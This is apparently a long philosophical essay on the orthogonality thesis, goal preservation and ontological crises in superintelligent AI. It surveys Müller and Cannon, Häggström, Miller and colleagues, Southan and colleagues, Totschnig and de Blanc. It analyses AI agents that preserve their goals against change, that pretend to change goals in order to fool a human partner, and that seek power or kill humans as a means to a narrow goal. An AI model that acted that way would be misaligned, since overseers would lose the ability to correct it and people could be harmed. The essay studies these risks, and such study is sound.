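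Yudkowsky argues that a critic must therefore claim that people could make such methods efficient for some goals but not others, and that nothing in the research hints at this. The challenge is fair, but the lack of a hint is weak evidence when nobody has built an efficient version for any goal. Yudkowsky also reports a doubt from Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, who thinks there is a significant chance, though not the most likely outcome, that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited resources. These might be goals about an agent's own sensory data, since they may be the only goals it can properly check when it retrains itself. This would count against the no-extra-difficulty claim, but it would not support the view that intelligence brings kindness, because kindness might be one of the unstable goals.

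### A universal machine for goals

The arcade game Breakout came out in 1976 and ran on circuits made for that game alone. Games now run on general-purpose processors, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Some people expect AI to develop similarly, towards "goal-complete" systems, which accept any goal as an input and effectively steer the future towards it. The comparison supports the view that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goal, because a processor doesn't determine which program it runs.

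One objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems in the mathematics of optimisation. Roughly, no search method does better than blind search when averaged over every possible function it might have to maximise. For example, if three closed boxes may each contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, so no order of opening them is better than any other. The objection is that if a goal can be any assignment of values to states of the world, a superintelligence will do no better on average than a machine that acts at random.

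The usual reply is that real environments aren't random. If coins tended to lie in neighbouring boxes, you could use one find to decide where to look next. This is right about environments, but the objection can also be made about random goals, and the reply doesn't fully answer that version. If each place in the town from the last section were given a random score, the ambulance with the map could take the list, find the highest score and drive there. On average it would do better than an ambulance that wandered at random. The theorems apply to searchers that can find out how good each option is only by trying it, not to an agent that knows both its goal and how to get around. The agent can know how to get around because the roads don't change at random.

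The objection does show that "any goal" can't include every goal that mathematics allows. A goal that gave a separate value to each arrangement of the world's atoms would be too long to write down, let alone pursue. Universal computers have a similar limit, since most strings of digits are too long for any real machine to print. Armstrong already excludes goals that are too complex to manage, but that doesn't exclude a short goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible".

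Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that such exclusions could make the thesis empty. For example, defenders exclude circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition. If it means any goal that nobody has yet ruled out, later theorems may rule out more. The number of possible minds doesn't reassure Geraschenko, because a theorem can rule something out for every member of an infinite set. For example, none of the infinitely many whole numbers has two different prime factorisations.

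In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky agreed that the number of possible minds doesn't settle the matter. He argued that the disputes about AI would be the same if we considered only agents without circular preferences, because that restriction excludes neither a paperclip maximiser nor a friendly AI. His argument seems right for the exclusions we know about. Geraschenko is also right that a future theorem could exclude more, but the critics haven't yet produced one that excludes a paperclip maximiser.

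### Whose goal is it?

Suppose engineers have a planner that accepts any goal typed into it. They can write one goal into its permanent memory and remove the keyboard. The planner will then pursue that goal without further orders, and it need not be pursuing some deeper goal instead. On most accounts, that makes the goal its own. This is the simplest way to get from serving a goal to holding one, and it requires only that the planner's knowledge and search procedure don't depend on the goal.

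The same trick wouldn't work on every flexible system. Suppose a robot does whatever people ask because it wants them to recharge its battery. If engineers remove its keyboard, it may go on following its last order, but its final goal will still be a charged battery. If it finds a power socket it can use by itself, it may abandon the order. A system's ability to serve any goal is therefore better evidence that a capable system can have any goal when we know it has no other motive for serving.

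The payment argument doesn't show whether an agent that has a goal would keep it, because people who make paperclips for money have no reason to protect their interest in paperclips once the money stops. Yudkowsky uses a different example to address this, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become kind, since a kinder version would make fewer paperclips.

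Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random. He found that instrumental rationality biases such agents towards preserving their desires. But a bias can have exceptions, and an agent with a reason to keep a goal may still fail to keep it, as when people who want to stay in love fall out of it. An AI that learns or redesigns itself might similarly change its goal by accident, although a very capable one would have safeguards that people lack.

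Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, responds to a talk in which Fox argued that a superintelligence wouldn't change its goals as people do, because it wouldn't have their conflicting motives. Cannon replies that animals and even existing programs have competing goals that adjust their behaviour to the context, and asks whether an inflexible intelligence would be a superintelligence. But an agent can adjust its behaviour to the context without changing its final goal, as a chess program does when it switches from attack to defence.

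He also asks whether an agent could win chess games or make money if its methods destroyed the conditions for playing chess or using money. It couldn't, but a competent agent would see this and choose other methods. The example shows a limit on how an agent can pursue such a goal, but doesn't show that the agent would give the goal up.

### From what is possible to what is likely

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent AIs that people might build. They might all end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have, which he calls incompleteness. He argues mostly against convergence. Designers with an unusual goal would try hard to stop their AI from drifting towards another one, and a critic of the thesis must say that they would fail even if they knew of the danger.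 He adds that if designers miss their target, their AIs might end up with a wider range of goals instead of a narrower one.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay that reported the two polls criticises this strategy. As Armstrong himself says, incompleteness alone would refute the thesis, yet he spends much of his effort on convergence, a stronger claim. The essay adds that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice even if everything Armstrong says a critic must accept is false. Most developers don't want to destroy the world, for instance, so most may build AIs compatible with human life. The easiest way to build a very capable AI might also be to copy the human brain, along with much of human motivation.

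The best reply is that some writers did make the stronger claim. Armstrong cites some who held that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and others who held that any AI would tend towards certain moralities if it started with a few mild constraints. He also says that his argument works against incompleteness, though less well, and that it doesn't prove the thesis for AIs that people could build. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

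This defence works better for Armstrong's paper than for some uses of it. He also says that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which a reader could easily take to mean that intelligent agents are about equally likely to have any goal. His arguments don't support that, because developers don't pick at random from all possible minds, even though an astronomical number of those minds may have strange goals.

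The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar complaint on Econlib (2016). Responding to Yudkowsky's summary of the dangers, he called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, including humans, is automatically nice. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers danger from the orthogonality thesis alone, but Yudkowsky's summary had other premises, such as that an AI could harm people without hating them and that its abilities might grow very quickly.

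The possibility claim can still affect what we should expect, because it removes one reason for confidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes only that if most final goals would lead an agent to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a new AI won't do so. To conclude more, we need to know how people make these systems. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal, and separately that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of goals that are hard to predict or shape. The second claim is about training methods, so it needs evidence about training.

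A goal that a finished agent could pursue might be useless for training one. Suppose developers reward a system only when it cures a disease. An untrained system will probably never earn the reward, so it will have nothing to learn from. Dung notes this exception for rewards that come too rarely, and leaves open whether almost any reward could train a superintelligence's broad abilities. If only some rewards can produce those abilities, and rewards shape final goals, highly capable systems may tend to have a narrower range of goals than the possibility claim allows.

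The argument from flexibility therefore strongly supports the possibility claim, if we exclude incoherent and unmanageably complex goals. It supports the no-extra-difficulty claim only in part. Working out how to make paperclips should be no harder for an agent that wants them than for one that is paid to make them, but the argument doesn't show that every goal is equally easy to keep. The argument also doesn't establish the prediction claim.

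## Would a generally intelligent agent reconsider its own final goals?

An agent that can plan for almost any goal might also think about its own goal and decide that it isn't worth pursuing. Many people expect a truly intelligent machine to do this, because they think a mind far better than ours would notice that filling the universe with paperclips is pointless. Müller and Cannon use a careful version of this idea against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity.

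### One word with two meanings

The standard argument has two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they seem to show that an AI nobody can control might have a goal that is fatal to us.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means the general intelligence that humans have. They quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises.

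One could reply that a general intelligence also has instrumental intelligence, so the thesis applies to it anyway. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of such a mind, and the rest might still change the goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises doesn't repair the argument, whichever meaning is used. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Even a person whose upbringing had left them caring only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, so an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to say that such an agent couldn't reflect on its goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them as a result, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon object that humans sometimes reflect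 on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superhuman at finding good moves, but they pose no threat because they have no information about anything outside their games. A program would have to take account of the wider world to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon think that an AI able to do that should also be able to reflect on its goals.

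### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon describe looking beyond the board as a change of frame, where a frame is the set of considerations that a system treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier with his general. The soldier may be clever about carrying out his orders and staying alive, but the problem he faces stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because changes on the battlefield alter what matters, and she may even decide to lose a battle to win the war.

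They also use an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a computer with the goal of playing chess as well as possible. It realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play if it doesn't survive. It might study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal. The computer is thinking beyond the frame of chess moves, much as the general thinks beyond a single battle.

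Müller and Cannon then imagine a massively improved AlphaGo and list the thoughts it could have if the standard argument were right. It could work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that dominating the world would improve its chances. But it couldn't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can work out that bribery is relevant can't also work out that reflecting on its goals is relevant, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

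### From wider means to different ends

These examples support the claim that an AI would need a flexible sense of what is relevant before it could escape human control. They give much less support to the claim that such an AI would revise its final goals. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war. To reconsider a deeper goal, she would have to doubt that her side ought to win, and she can be superb at moving between battles without ever doubting that. Omohundro's computer likewise attends to electricity and psychology because they affect its chess.

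The line between the two sets of thoughts is therefore not arbitrary. A consideration is relevant to an agent if it affects how well the agent achieves its goal. Bribery can be relevant to winning at Go, and so can the fact that people stop trusting those who break promises. But the idea that promises matter in themselves doesn't help a Go program win. The program might still think a great deal about ethics, since it would have to predict the behaviour of people who care about ethics.

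Another of Müller and Cannon's examples comes closer to supporting their argument. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. The adult might also stop playing to deal with something more important. But winning was probably never a final goal for the adult, who cared about the child before the game began.

People care about many things and can use some to judge others. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that we often reflect on our goals when they conflict. An agent with a single final goal would have no other final goal to judge it by, so the human examples are weak evidence about a paperclip maximiser. They are better evidence about a machine with several vague and conflicting goals, which may be what AI developers build.

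### What makes one goal better than another?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström responds to each of Müller and Cannon's four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever human minds can do. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goal, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

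Häggström is less sure how often such an agent would reflect on its final goals. It would think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. Humans seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and a superintelligence might do so even more. But he calls this a wild extrapolation, and thinks the answer may depend on how the AI's designers build it.

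His main argument is that reflection would rarely lead to a new final goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. In most situations, keeping its present goal would lead to more, so it does.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't set aside its interest in paperclips and use a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the final goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that measure, and then to pursue that.

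Häggström's answer is consistent, but it makes part of the dispute a matter of definition. If any machine that gives up paperclips on reflection never had them as its final goal, then no machine could give up a final goal in this way, whatever we observed it doing. Häggström also assumes that a highly intelligent machine could have the number of paperclips as its deepest criterion, and critics can still question that.

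### Considering a thought without accepting it

Häggström also answers the complaint that some thoughts are inaccessible to the Go program. He distinguishes weak accessibility, which means that the program can consider whether a proposition is true, from strong accessibility, which means that it can also come to accept the proposition. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it might not come to accept that keeping them is better.

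An agent can fail to accept a proposition without being stupid. Häggström's example is that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because it's false. He argues that some of the moral propositions on Müller and Cannon's list are also false from the Go program's point of view, such as the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If the program's utility depends only on how many games it wins, and the killing wouldn't change that number, the killing has zero utility.

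He doubts that general intelligence includes anything beyond instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. If he is right, "intelligence" doesn't have the two meanings that Müller and Cannon's objection depends on.

Häggström suggests that humans change their goals so readily because they are confused about them. We search for the meaning of life because we lack a clear view of our final goals, if we have any at all. Some of us try one goal after another until something feels right, and other people can influence us fairly easily. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know its final goal, so it would not have this trouble. The closest human comparison Häggström offers is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

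He offers no evidence that confusion is the right explanation, and the comparison with the addict is awkward, since many addicts badly want to stop. A person can also change their mind about what matters because they have understood something better. But Müller and Cannon use human examples to argue that general intelligence brings goal revision with it, and those examples don't establish the connection if people could be revising their goals for some other reason.

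Müller and Cannon foresaw a different defence, which they call relativism. If every goal is as good as every other, reflection can't show that one is better, and even a general intelligence would have no reason to revise its goals. They say that anyone who relies on this should admit it, and that such a person couldn't discuss with anyone else whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is highly sceptical about objective moral truths and yet debates ethical questions almost every day.

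People who don't believe in objective moral truth can still discover that two of their values conflict, or that a policy they supported has effects they hate. Häggström's argument can therefore allow for reflection, as long as it starts from what the agent already cares about, which for a pure paperclip maximiser is only paperclips.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström takes "better" to mean better for the agent's own goal. He recognises that a critic may reject this reading in favour of a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's goal, so he tries two. The Go program could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments many times over, or that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He expects it to respond to either fact with "Yes, but so what".

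Häggström thinks the critic's best hope is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. But these truths would change an AI's goal only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and knowing them would compel it to act on them. He calls this combination of three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about all three. Someone who gave each claim an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, should give the combination a probability of one in eight.

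If the combination is true, however, the critics win a great deal. No sufficiently intelligent agent could keep pursuing a goal that morality condemns, so the possibility claim itself would be false for all such goals. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning about reflection would then fail. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips. (Totschnig challenges fixed goals without appealing to moral truth.)

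Philosophers have long disagreed about whether knowledge alone can motivate action. Müller and Cannon cite Kant for the view that more rational beings have better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no motivation to act on any of them. In a note that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom says that Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. For instance, some beliefs might motivate some minds without motivating every possible mind.

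Müller and Cannon doubt that an agent can have moral insight without moral motivation, since several ethical traditions hold that truly knowing an act is right gives a person some motivation to do it. They also point out that anyone who assumes a superintelligence would lack this motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI is dangerous. They are right about the argument for danger, but the thesis, as a claim about what is possible, requires much less than that assumption. It would be enough if one highly intelligent agent could know what is right and not care. Critics need to show that no such agent could exist, and the human cases they cite can't establish that for every possible mind.

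Even if every superintelligence had to follow the true morality, humans might not survive. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position. So the existence of moral truths could refute the orthogonality thesis without making superintelligent AI safe.

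Häggström is sceptical of the whole combination, but he thinks we should assign it some probability between zero and one. This lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at roughly 10 per cent.

### Reasons to keep a goal, and exceptions

Häggström's point about the agent's criterion comes from what he calls the Omohundro-Bostrom theory, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the idea that agents with different final goals will share instrumental goals such as staying alive, improving themselves and keeping their final goals intact. The reasoning for goal preservation goes as follows:

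1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to do most for its present final goal.
2. Changing its final goal, or letting someone else change it, is one of the actions it can choose.
3. A future version of the agent with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
4. So the agent will usually choose to keep its present goal.

By the same reasoning, the agent should change its goal whenever step 3 fails. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström, lists three exceptions that Omohundro described in 2008. An agent may have preferences about the form of its own goal. Storing the goal may take up so many resources that a simpler goal would be worth having. Changing the goal may also lead other agents to behave better. For example, an agent might make itself value revenge even when taking revenge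 leaves it worse off. If its opponents could see that it really had changed, they might not attack.

Häggström gives a more extravagant example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. An AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures a less powerful paperclip maximiser and reads its final goal from its code. It orders the captive to adopt the same goal as its own. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal at once.

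Häggström notes that the example of the captive works under the two classical theories of rational choice but seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory developed partly with blackmail in mind. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory considers what would happen if it were the kind of agent that never gave in. A blackmailer who could predict its refusal might not make the threat.

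### A promise that Alice can believe

Miller and colleagues examine Omohundro's exception about other agents in more detail. In one of their cases, an AI promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, and Alice knows this.

Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips wants to borrow Alice's machine and promises her a reward for lending it. The AI will make 100 paperclips with the machine and 30 without it, and the reward would use up enough wire to make 20 paperclips. After borrowing the machine, the AI would have 100 paperclips if it broke its promise and 80 if it kept it. It would break the promise, so Alice refuses to lend the machine and the AI makes 30.

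Now suppose the AI changes its final goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the change. Breaking the promise would be worth 100 − 50 = 50, and keeping it would be worth 80. Alice can see that the AI will keep its promise, so she lends the machine. The AI ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 30, which is better by the standard of its original goal.

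This AI has come to care about keeping promises for their own sake, which is close to one of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon said the standard argument rules out. It got there through instrumental reasoning alone, adopting the new value because it was useful, not because it had found fault with its old goal. If the AI could have fooled Alice, it would have done even better by only pretending to change.

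Miller and colleagues therefore say that an AI will usually change its goal only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. A reputation for honesty could sometimes lead other agents to treat the AI just as well without a change of goal, but not when the AI could gain enough from a single betrayal.

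How far an AI would go depends on its environment. The paper considers three situations:

- An AI that is far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need anyone's trust, so it can keep any goal.
- An AI that has to deal with a few powerful agents will probably make some changes to its goal, and these will depend partly on how well it understands game theory.
- An AI among many equally advanced rivals, where any that falls slightly behind will die, may have to give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one that helps it survive. If the rivals can't agree to limit their competition, they may all end up with nearly the same goal.

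The last two situations count against the paper's strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which has to hold in every environment. The weak version still holds, because it only requires that each combination of intelligence and goal be possible in some environment, and a powerful AI with no rivals can keep any goal. The possibility claim also still holds.

Miller and colleagues admit that most of their cases could count against goal preservation instead of orthogonality. They count them against orthogonality because the changes depend on how intelligent the AI is. The cases seem to fit more naturally as objections to goal preservation, since in each one the AI starts out both intelligent and devoted to its original goal. Either way, they give little support to people who expect intelligence to make AI kinder, because a benevolent AI among deadly rivals would face the same pressure to give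 up its benevolence.

A series of sensible changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have opposed. In another of the paper's cases, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 10 million paperclips and 10 million thumbtacks, while giving in would mean no paperclips but 30 million thumbtacks. With half the weight on each product, war scores 10 million and giving in scores 15 million, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser now has the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips.

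The paperclip maximiser could have avoided this by making itself refuse any further change that was bad for its original goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less, because the maximiser could more easily have returned to that goal.

### The timing problem

In each of these exceptions, the agent has a reason to change its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not keep its goal even when it has no such reason. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. The Omohundro-Bostrom theory uses only means-rationality. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent never fails in this way by abandoning its goal, because it pursues the goal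 properly until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

Rhys Southan defended *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in a forum discussion. One example there concerns Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Whether she has failed depends on which goal we use to judge her refusal.

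| Ronya's choice on Monday | Failures by Monday's goal | Failures by the goal she has on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Abandon the goal | 1 | 0 |

The usual reasoning for goal preservation relies on the middle column, but Southan says that only the last column matters to instrumental rationality. He claims only that it wouldn't be irrational for AIs to abandon their goals. He doesn't predict that they will, or deny that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

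The "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality, a standard idea in philosophy, implies that giving up a goal isn't always irrational. Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon and believes that she must train for it, but doesn't intend to train. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes, she can become coherent by deciding to train, giving up the marathon, or no longer believing that she needs to train. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers object to treating these options as symmetrical. It would be odd for the woman to give up her belief just because she disliked training.

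The best reply in the discussion came from a critic who had also written a short post about the paper. The critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and decides not to press the button. Southan and his co-authors would say that she is never irrational, because by the time she stops painting she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is knowingly refusing a means she needs.

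Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply and called it the delay objection. They answer that an agent must not deprive itself of other means it will need, such as paint, but that a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent that gives up its goal never fails to achieve a goal it still has. The critic replies that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian fails to take those means while she still has the goal.

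The critic seems to be right about Marian if wanting a blue wall includes caring now whether the wall will be blue later. Other commenters made the same point. One doubted that an agent could have a goal without any desire to see it achieved, since someone who told their boss they had a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it would hardly have a goal at all. Southan accepts that some agents care about the future in this way, but he thinks an agent can also have a final goal in a shallower sense, and that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence will care about things as humans do.

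The disagreement is easier to see in the formulas that one commenter used. An agent might rank its options by either of these totals:

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ), summed over all future times t.

- sₜ is the state of the world at time t.
- V₀ is the value of that state according to the goal the agent has now, when it is choosing.
- Vₜ is the value of that state according to the goal the agent will have at time t.

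Suppose an agent wants paperclips and will make ten today either way. Tomorrow it will make ten more if it keeps its goal, or ten cakes if it switches to wanting cakes. V₀ counts only the paperclips, so keeping the goal scores 20, switching scores 10, and the agent keeps its goal. Vₜ also counts cakes made once the agent wants them, so both options score 20 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The commenter pointed out that an agent using Vₜ would actually want to give itself a goal that was very easy to achieve. Southan replied to a similar point that his argument isn't about what would satisfy an agent most, and that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, even if it doesn't satisfy anything.

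An agent that ranks its options by V₀ will normally protect its goal, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise. So the timing problem challenges the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, but it provides little reassurance about any particular AI. Southan agrees that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. Experiments are needed to find out whether the systems that people actually train protect their goals.

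The timing problem doesn't help Müller and Cannon much either. Southan says that the paper assumes a superintelligence that does not choose its ends for reasons, because people usually combine the theory of shared instrumental goals with the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence did choose its ends for reasons, showing that it might change them would be trivial. An agent that abandons the goal of making paperclips in the way the paper allows hasn't discovered that making them is pointless, and its next goal might be to make thumbtacks.

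## Do goals change as an agent's understanding of the world changes?

An agent that never doubts its goal may still have to work out what the goal means. Goals refer to things in the world, such as paperclips or human welfare, and an agent that keeps learning may find that nothing in the world quite matches what its goal refers to. It can find this out without moral insight, threats or offers of a bargain.

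LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. If she wanted above all to do God's will, she has to work out what to want instead once she concludes that there is no God. Her ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties she uses to represent the world, has changed.

### What counts as a paperclip?

Totschnig thinks that a generally intelligent AI could change its final goal in a similar way. He opposes what he calls the finality argument, a strict version of the case for goal preservation in which a rational agent will never choose to change its final goal. He admits that its defenders can plausibly explain away human changes of aim by saying, much as Häggström does, that people have no clear final goal. But he objects that an agent can understand its goal only through its picture of the world, so the argument is wrong to treat the agent's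 beliefs and its final goal as separate.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips has used up all the world's paper, and all the people who might have used paperclips, in making bent pieces of wire. If anything with the right shape counts as a paperclip, the AI can carry on, but if a paperclip has to be usable for clipping paper, the AI should have kept some paper and some people. Which definition is right depends on hard philosophical questions, such as what gives a word its meaning, and nobody can predict which answer a mind far cleverer than ours would reach.

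Programmers might specify objects of a certain alloy, shape and size instead of using the word "paperclip". Petersen thinks this might keep the goal fixed. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on other technical terms and ultimately on scientific theories. A size in millimetres, for example, depends on the metre, which since 1983 has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If the theories behind these terms turned out to be confused, the AI would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

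Totschnig compares this with goals phrased in the terms of obsolete science. Many eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose one of them had left instructions to remove as much phlogiston as possible from the air in a room. We could conclude that nobody can follow them, since phlogiston doesn't exist. Or we could ask what he would have wanted if he had known what we know, and fill the room with oxygen, which Joseph Priestley thought was air without phlogiston. The instructions don't determine which response is right. Lawyers have long argued over a similar question about interpreting old constitutions.

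This seems right, but it leaves open how far the goal would move. Relativity changed what physicists mean by length without changing the paperclips that factories make. Totschnig admits that any estimate of how much an AI's understanding would shift is speculative, but he still holds that an AI that interprets its own goal is effectively choosing it. That goes too far. A judge who interprets a law on dog licences has real discretion, but can't make the law mean whatever he likes.

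Totschnig also argues that a general AI would adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognises, because it would understand that a goal has force only if it serves some value. He considers this incontrovertible, but it assumes the point in dispute, since a final goal by definition doesn't serve any further value. An AI could know that people look for such values and still go on making paperclips without one.

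He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser and can't hope to control a superintelligence. His point about meaning supports the second conclusion much better than the first, because an AI that interprets its goal in ways we can't predict might settle on a harmful interpretation. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence so rigid about paperclips, but she doubts that "this failure of imagination" shows that one couldn't exist.

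### Translating a goal into a new ontology

The problem is easier to examine when the goal is a set of numbers, one for each state of the world that the agent can represent. If the agent replaces its ontology, it has values for states it no longer believes in and none for the new ones. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how the agent should rate any state.

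Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because new theories don't change the possible inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People build agents to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it.

His alternative is to match each new state with the old states it most resembles. The new state's value is then an average of the old values, weighted by how well each old state matches:

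U′(n) = Σ φ(o, n) × U(o), summed over every old state o.

- U(o) is the value that the agent gave to the old state o.
- φ(o, n) is the weight with which the new state n matches the old state o. The weights for each new state add up to 1.
- U′(n) is the value of the new state.

Suppose a robot nurse knows only two states, asleep and awake, and wants its patient to be asleep. It values "asleep" at 1 and "awake" at 0. It then learns that there are two kinds of sleep, deep sleep and dreaming sleep. It compares the brain waves in each new state with those it used to associate with sleep, and matches deep sleep to "asleep" with a weight of 0.9, dreaming sleep with 0.5 and waking with 0. For each state, the weights on "asleep" and "awake" add up to 1. The value of deep sleep is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Dreaming sleep gets 0.5 and waking gets 0.

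The robot could have compared muscle activity instead. In dreaming sleep, the brain is nearly as active as when a person is awake, but most muscles are almost paralysed. By this test, dreaming sleep looks more like sleep than deep sleep does.

| New state | Value if the robot compares brain waves | Value if the robot compares muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dreaming sleep | 0.5 | 0.9 |
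| Awake | 0 | 0 |

The weights are made up, but the difference between the two kinds of sleep is real. If one drug produces deep sleep and another produces dreaming sleep, the robot will choose the first drug under one matching and the second under the other. The robot started with the same goal and learned the same facts in both cases, but the different matching gave it a different goal.

De Blanc looked for a way to choose the matching automatically and tested it on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

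De Blanc's program looks for the matching that best lets each model stand in for the other. It translates a new state into old ones, uses the old model to predict the result of a move, translates that result back, and measures how far it differs from the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict the agent will see. It starts from random matchings and improves them step by step until it finds no small change that helps.

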